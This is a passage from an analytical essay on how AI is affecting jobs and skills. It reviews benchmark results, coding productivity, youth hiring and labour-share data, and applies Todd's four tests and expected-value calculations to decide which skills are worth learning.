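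The AI isn't cheap yet, either. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every project used the full amount, each acceptable one would cost about $950, and somebody would still have to find the acceptable ones. The median client pays a person about $200. At the slowest yearly price fall that Roodman and Bye measured, the AI's cost would drop to about that level within a year.

Finding the acceptable projects is hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and tuned it on older models, where its pass rate matched that of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, it passed two to three times as many projects as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a business that relied on it would send its clients a lot of bad work.

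Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on these tests would not mean that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models that top Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short when Epoch tried them on its own staff's work.

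AI progress seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers for more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", sudden jumps in ability on a narrow set of tasks. AI mostly improved gradually on many tasks at once, which would give workers in a given occupation some warning.

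### One success or sixteen in a row

Employers also care whether AI can do a task consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right four times each, the average fell to 86%.

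If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Such failures are easier to manage than random ones, because an employer who discovers them can give that kind of task to a person. If an AI system enters 1,000 transactions a week with 97% accuracy and the mistakes are random, an accountant who doesn't know which 30 are wrong has to check all 1,000.

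People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual human raters, working without calculators, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to repeat the exercise. The team also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so 86% is weak evidence about reliability on ordinary work.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and longer reasoning helped far less with these than with text. People did best on the picture questions and worst on logic and mathematics, where models are strongest. This pattern may partly explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, and it suggests that a person checking AI's work is most useful when the work is visual.

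### More code, fewer extra products

AI has gone furthest in programming, so that is the best place to see what happens to finished output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a company accepts without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence about the value of that code. Developers told to double their output have a reason to split one change into two. When output doubles, a constant share of reverted changes also means twice as many reverts, and a change can be useless without being bad enough to revert.

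Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law alone could explain a gap of this size. If writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and is now 2.8 times as fast, the whole release is 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for approval. Some of these steps may get slower. If each developer submits ten changes a week instead of five, and a colleague needs twenty minutes to review each one, reviewing takes 200 minutes per developer each week instead of 100.

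Some of the missing output may not appear in a count of releases. Companies write software for their own staff, clean up old code and put more into each new version, as Bun's developers did when they replaced the whole program in a single port. Developers who can build a prototype in an hour also build more of them and discard most.

The flat downloads may mean that the additional software isn't worth much. But people have limited time to try new programs, so a better program may take users from a worse one, leaving total downloads unchanged even though users are better off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what users pay for and keep using.

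### Young workers and hiring

The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no comparable loss across the workforce.

This comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, but not other causes that hit junior staff in exposed occupations hardest. For example, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and software companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic took on fewer graduates. AI could account for all of the 19% or only part of it.

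In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true. If a firm of 100 people normally replaces the ten who leave each year and now replaces only eight, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by 2%. The timing is weak evidence against AI having caused the whole change, because the models of late 2022 could do very little office work. Employers might have cut back because they expected better models, but hiring records can't show what they expected.

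Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI caused at least some of the decline. An economy-wide average could still hide losses in a few occupations, such as translation or junior programming.

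Companies' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable than any of these studies. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Executives may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor, which would inflate the count, but the count also leaves out jobs that companies decided not to advertise because of AI. US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even if every attribution were correct, AI would account for only about 1% of layoffs.

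Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced job openings for some young people in exposed occupations, though nobody has measured the size of the reduction well. None of them shows that AI has reduced total employment.

### Productivity and the workers' share

If AI were already enabling the same number of people to do much more work, output per hour should be rising quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

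The figure rules out an enormous effect so far, but AI could still be having a useful one. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that took up 6% of working hours. Output per hour would rise by about 3%, or one percentage point a year if the gain built up over three years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. The figure also leaves out benefits that people get free or cheaply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. GDP doesn't include most of that value.

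The workers' share of income has changed more noticeably. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it is lower than the 60% that economists often use for the labour share.)

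Restrepo and others expect automation to reduce workers' share of income, but that share began falling decades before language models, and economists have blamed the decline on global trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. A rough calculation helps to set an upper limit on AI's part in it. In July, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of US income. In the accounting firm described earlier, each dollar spent on AI replaced seven dollars of wages. If every customer of the two companies were American and did the same, workers would lose about $700 billion a year, more than 2% of national income.

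That would also be about seven million jobs at average pay, and researchers have found nothing on that scale. AI has therefore probably contributed little to the record low, unless employers have been cutting pay and keeping their staff, which Imas expects to happen first. Data on pay by occupation would show whether they have, especially for new hires, since employers rarely cut an existing employee's salary.

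### What would separate the three views

People who expect AI to do most cognitive work within a few years did not predict large job losses by 2026. They expected progress to appear first in tests and AI research, and it has. Their most specific forecast has been less accurate. A commenter in a 2025 forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that a curve in AI 2027 reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. Public models reached four hours in 2026, if the estimate of five hours for GPT-6 Astra is about right.

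People who expect AI to take decades to do most cognitive work were badly wrong about how it would perform on tests, but the results from employees' own tasks are roughly what they would predict. The results also haven't refuted the view that adoption will be slow. Sayash Kapoor, one of that view's two main proponents, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

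Both of these last two camps expect little change in employment, one because AI isn't good enough and the other because offices are slow to change, so employment figures that show little change can't settle their disagreement. Freelance work is a more useful market to watch because offices hardly matter there. Someone who hires a freelancer for a $200 animation has no payroll to reorganise and no regulator to persuade, and can switch to AI as soon as it is good enough. The entries below are inferences from each view, not published forecasts.

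| What to watch by the end of 2028 | Within a few years | Decades away | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on lab employees' own tasks | Catches up with METR's tests | Stays far behind them | Could go either way |
| Remote Labor Index | AI passes on most projects | Progress levels off well below half | Could go either way |
| Freelance prices for work AI can do | Collapse in most fields | Fall only in a few fields | Fall long before salaries do |
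| Jobs and pay in exposed salaried occupations | Losses spread from young workers to everyone | Little change | Tasks change much more than headcount |

If AI could complete 80% of the index's projects to a passing standard and salaried designers still had their jobs two years later, that would be strong evidence of slow adoption. If AI stalled at 30%, their continued employment would not be evidence either way, because AI could not yet replace them. Freelance platforms already record prices by type of project and could publish them every month.

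## Which skills to build when the date is uncertain

The results that could settle when AI will do most cognitive work may not arrive until 2028 or later. Someone choosing a course this winter has to pick a skill without knowing whether that will happen in three years or in thirty.

### Four tests for a skill

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, offers four tests of whether AI will raise the value of a skill:

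- AI finds it hard, because little data on it exists, success takes years to measure, or people want a human to do it.
- People need it to put AI to use.
- It produces something the world wants much more of.
- Other people find it hard to learn.

The third test is whether people buy more when the price falls. When cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. With the same number of branches, 38% of tellers would have lost their jobs. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened so many more that total teller employment kept rising until 2008, then fell once customers could bank online. By contrast, people file one tax return a year however little it costs, so lower prices would not protect the accountant's job in the same way.

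The fourth test is about competition from newcomers. Ride-sharing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a later chapter by Todd, says drivers' wages fell by about 20% while their number tripled. The chapter recommends skills that are already valuable, pass at least two of the tests and are quick to learn relative to what they pay.

The ratings below apply the tests as of December 2026. They are inferences from Todd's reasons and from what AI has done since he wrote.

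| Skill | Hard for AI | Needed to put AI to use | World wants much more | Hard for others to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing AI systems | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Management | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research taste | Partly, and less than in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communication and trust | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Getting things done in government | Yes | No | No | Yes |
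| Electrical work in data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routine writing | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Routine coding | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Directing AI systems means choosing the problem, writing clear instructions, setting up checks and taking responsibility for the result. Todd recommends it above everything else. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had let them do. In the answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them. The paper concludes that AI's ability to supply skill is ahead of its ability to judge its own work reliably, so developers have to do the judging.

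But Todd also says that anyone can learn to direct AI in their present job, so the skill fails his fourth test. Any extra pay for it may last only until colleagues learn it too. That hardly matters to the learner, because the skill is so easy to learn.

The case for building communication skills is more mixed. Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, expects employers to value people who can find what matters in a large volume of AI output and turn it into action that others understand and trust. AI can already do some of this filtering, but trust takes years to earn, so a newcomer can't quickly compete with someone whose clients have relied on her for a decade.

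Todd expects citizens to keep wanting humans to make government decisions, and officials to adopt AI slowly. However, budgets limit how many officials a government hires, and AI can write many of junior officials' briefings. The advice therefore suits people who can move beyond routine analysis.

In a later chapter, Todd says plumbing does badly on every test except the first. That seems harsh, since plumbers train for years. His better argument, which he made to 80,000 Hours in May 2026, is that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber instead, because office jobs still pay much more. Suppose office pay starts at $100,000 and falls by 5% a year, while a plumber's pay starts at $60,000 and rises by 3%. The plumber's annual pay would be higher after about six years, but their total earnings would take about fourteen years to catch up.

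### Ratings that depend on the AI of 2025

Todd based some of his reasons on what AI could do in mid-2025. He wrote that it could manage software tasks of about an hour, but was still not great at new conceptual insights and could not get shelves installed in an office. METR now puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Programmers and mathematicians can therefore no longer count on work being safe from automation because it takes a few days or needs a new idea. Todd had warned that faster progress could overturn his assessment.

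One of his examples lasted longer. In 2025 he noted that AI played Pokémon worse than most seven-year-olds, and he made much the same comparison in May 2026.

Research taste has lost the most protection from automation. Todd had listed it among the hardest things to automate, but in P-Zero's early results Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Taste is safer where the answer takes years to arrive, as when a charity decides which disease to study. Management has lost some protection too. An AI agent can draw up plans and track progress, but a person still has to settle a quarrel between colleagues or take the blame for a failed product.

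The ratings for government, manual work and trust have changed less, because they depend on laws, robots and buyers' preferences.

Todd's advice on coding has held up fairly well. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, a version of the same article, he suggests that spending one or two months learning to code may have become more valuable, even if spending years on it has become less so. Someone who understands the basics can tell an AI agent what to build and notice when it has gone wrong.

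### When a $40,000 skill pays

Suppose a skill costs $40,000 to learn and adds $10,000 a year to your pay until AI does the work. You give a 40% chance to that happening in 3 years, 30% to 10 years and 30% to 30 years. The expected extra pay is

0.4 × $30,000 + 0.3 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $300,000 = $132,000

That leaves an expected gain of $92,000 after the cost. The 30-year case supplies $90,000 of the $132,000, although you think it probably won't happen. The most likely outcome is a loss of $10,000. If you planned only for the most likely date, you would turn down a skill that is well worth its cost on average.

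Money that arrives later is worth less, because you could have invested the $40,000 in the meantime. The *discount rate* is the yearly return you give up. At 5%, $10,000 received in ten years is worth about $6,100 today. Time spent studying also matters, because AI keeps improving while you learn. The table shows the expected value today of the extra pay, assuming you pay the full cost at the start. The skill is worth learning where that value is above $40,000.

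| Discount rate | Earning at once | After 2 years' study | After 4 years' study | Chance of the 3-year case that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $132,000 | $112,000 | $96,000 | 94% |
| 5% | $80,000 | $62,000 | $48,000 | 86% |
| 10% | $57,000 | $39,000 | $28,000 | 71% |
| 15% | $44,000 | $28,000 | $18,000 | 51% |
| 20% | $36,000 | $21,000 | $12,000 | 24% |

The last column assumes that you can start earning immediately and that the 10-year and 30-year cases stay equally likely. With the original odds, the answer changes at a discount rate of about 17%. If you are sure that AI will do the work within ten years, and move the 30-year case's 30% probability to the 3-year case, the answer changes at a rate between 6% and 7%.

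At a 5% discount rate, turning down a skill that pays at once makes sense only if you are at least 86% sure of the 3-year case. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and buyers may keep paying people for some time after it arrives. Even someone who accepts that forecast has good reason to pick up most skills that are quick and cheap to learn. Routine coding may be an exception, because AI already does much of it.

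Long training is much harder to justify. With eight years of study, the figure at 5% is only about $31,000. 80,000 Hours calls eight years in medical school a much riskier choice than it used to be. The example shows that the delay takes away a large part of medicine's value, but not that medicine is a bad choice, since doctors earn far more than $10,000 a year extra and have legal protection.

*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) proposes the simpler rule that advice should be worth following even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. This rule excludes panicked advice, but it approves long courses too easily. Eight years of study followed by seven years of extra pay would bring in $70,000, so the course passes, even though it loses money on average at a 5% discount rate.

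The calculation also leaves out two possible changes in pay, which would have opposite effects on the result. Pay for the skill may rise while AI does the tasks around it, then fall. It may also decline gradually, long before AI does all the work.

A loss of $10,000 would also be harder on someone who had borrowed the whole $40,000, because she would still owe money when the extra pay stopped. She could reduce the risk by training in stages, perhaps starting with a $3,000 course that helps at work right away and deciding on the rest a year later.

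### Building wealth or building skills

In his July 2026 talk in Seoul, Narayanan said that people who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years may try to get rich before their skills lose value, as many in Silicon Valley are doing. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, and says that those who agree should build judgement, taste and skills that complement AI. He warns that anyone who pursues wealth instead and turns out to be wrong about AI may waste the best time in history to build such skills.

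He says less about the opposite mistake. Someone who wrongly builds skills instead of saving could end up with few savings and abilities that nobody pays for, in an economy where most income goes to the owners of capital.

The $40,000 example shows roughly how much each mistake costs. Suppose one person puts the money in a fund that returns 5% a year, and another buys the skill and saves the extra pay in the same fund.

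| When AI does the work | Fund only | Skill, with the extra pay saved | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | $46,000 | $32,000 | $15,000, for the person who chose the skill |
| After 30 years | $173,000 | $664,000 | $492,000, for the person who chose the fund |

This comparison makes the advantage of skills look larger than it is, because shares in the right companies might return far more than 5% a year if AI replaced most workers within three years. At 30% a year, the fund would reach $88,000 and the skill's savings only $40,000. The $48,000 shortfall would also hurt more when wages had collapsed and people were living mostly on savings.

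Short dates and high discount rates therefore go together, so a person who expects the 3-year case should probably also use one of the lower rows of the earlier table, where the skill looks worse.

Most people can combine the two strategies. Todd recommends saving more as well as learning, and a job at a growing company that uses AI can provide both pay and practice. The strategies conflict most when training is long and expensive, because it uses up savings and delays the first salary.

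Todd's advice on dates also depends on a person's age. He described three scenarios to 80,000 Hours: AGI by about 2030, automated AI research only in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. He was discussing how to do good rather than earn more, and suggested that young people mostly plan for the second scenario. Someone with ten years' experience in government might have 10 to 100 times as much influence as a new graduate, so preparing for a date can be worthwhile even if it isn't the most likely one. An established official gains less from further preparation and can concentrate on the next few years.

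### Fewer places to gain experience

People learn many of the skills that do well on Todd's tests by first doing simpler work under supervision on the job, and AI is making that simpler work cheap.

Suppose a trainee accountant costs her firm $60,000 a year, including a senior colleague's time, and does $50,000 worth of routine bookkeeping. Training her costs the firm a net $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same bookkeeping for $2,000, that net cost rises to $58,000. Once she is experienced, a rival that trains nobody can hire her. Each firm therefore has a reason to stop training, even if all of them will need experienced accountants later.

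*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a skill pipeline problem in software, where companies hire fewer junior developers and those they do hire may learn less because AI does so much of their work.

A shortage of senior staff would take a long time to show. For example, a profession might have 1,000 senior members, of whom 50 retire each year. It hires 100 trainees a year, and half of them become senior after five years. If it cuts hiring to 60 a year, the number of senior members stays at 1,000 for five years. After that, the profession gains 30 a year and loses 50, so fifteen years after the cut it has 800.

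If AI can do senior work by then, the other 200 won't be needed. Otherwise, the people who did get trained will be scarce and probably well paid. A junior post with good supervision is therefore a bet on the long case, like the $40,000 skill, and may be worth taking at lower pay.

For people who can't find such a post, Todd suggests small, growing organisations, where new staff get responsibility sooner, or side projects such as running an event or an online shop. Both give practice at making decisions, but are a weaker substitute for the part of an apprenticeship where someone more experienced explains what you did wrong.

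### Losing the skill needed to check AI

People who do get experience may learn less from it if AI does the difficult parts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that tested people without AI after they had practised with it, including work by Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues.

| Trial | People | What AI did during practice | Later result without AI, compared with a control group |
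|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | About 1,000 school pupils, across all groups | Answered maths questions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | The same trial, another group | Gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 software developers | Helped with an unfamiliar code library | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 learners | Anything they asked | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
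| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people | Anything they asked | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues (2026) | 968 people | Commented on their attempts at empathic conversation | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

A gain of 0.98 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 84% of the control group, so AI can also teach people very well. The kind of help seems to matter more than whether people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that in the developers' trial, AI users learned less and did not finish significantly faster, and those who handed the work to AI scored lowest.

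*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers.

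The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank, with AI users later solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among AI users, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of this difference may come from existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

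The fraction trials lasted about fifteen minutes and paid people the same regardless of their accuracy, so participants may just have been less willing to work after losing a convenient tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that trials like these don't by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. Barcaui's result after 45 days is better evidence of such a loss, but it comes from one small trial about learning something new.

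There is less evidence on people who already had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI. When doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it is serious, because these doctors were losing the ability to notice what an AI system had missed.

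Suppose the accountant's AI makes 30 mistakes in every 1,000 transactions. If she catches 90% of them, 3 get through. If relying on AI has lowered her rate to 75%, between 7 and 8 get through. But if a better model makes only 10 mistakes, she lets through 2 or 3 even at the lower rate, slightly fewer on average than the 3 she missed when she was more skilled. Losing the skill does the most harm where AI improves slowly or a single mistake can do great damage. She may not notice the loss, because her finished work can look better than ever.

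Narayanan tries to avoid what he calls a "dependence spiral", in which people give AI the tasks they are worst at and then never learn them. He masters a task himself before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week learning and trying out new ways of working. Few employers would allow a quarter of a forty-hour week for this. The accountant could do something less time-consuming, such as reconciling one client's accounts by hand each month before looking at the AI's version. That might take her two hours, and she could count the mistakes she and the AI each made to judge whether she can still check its work.
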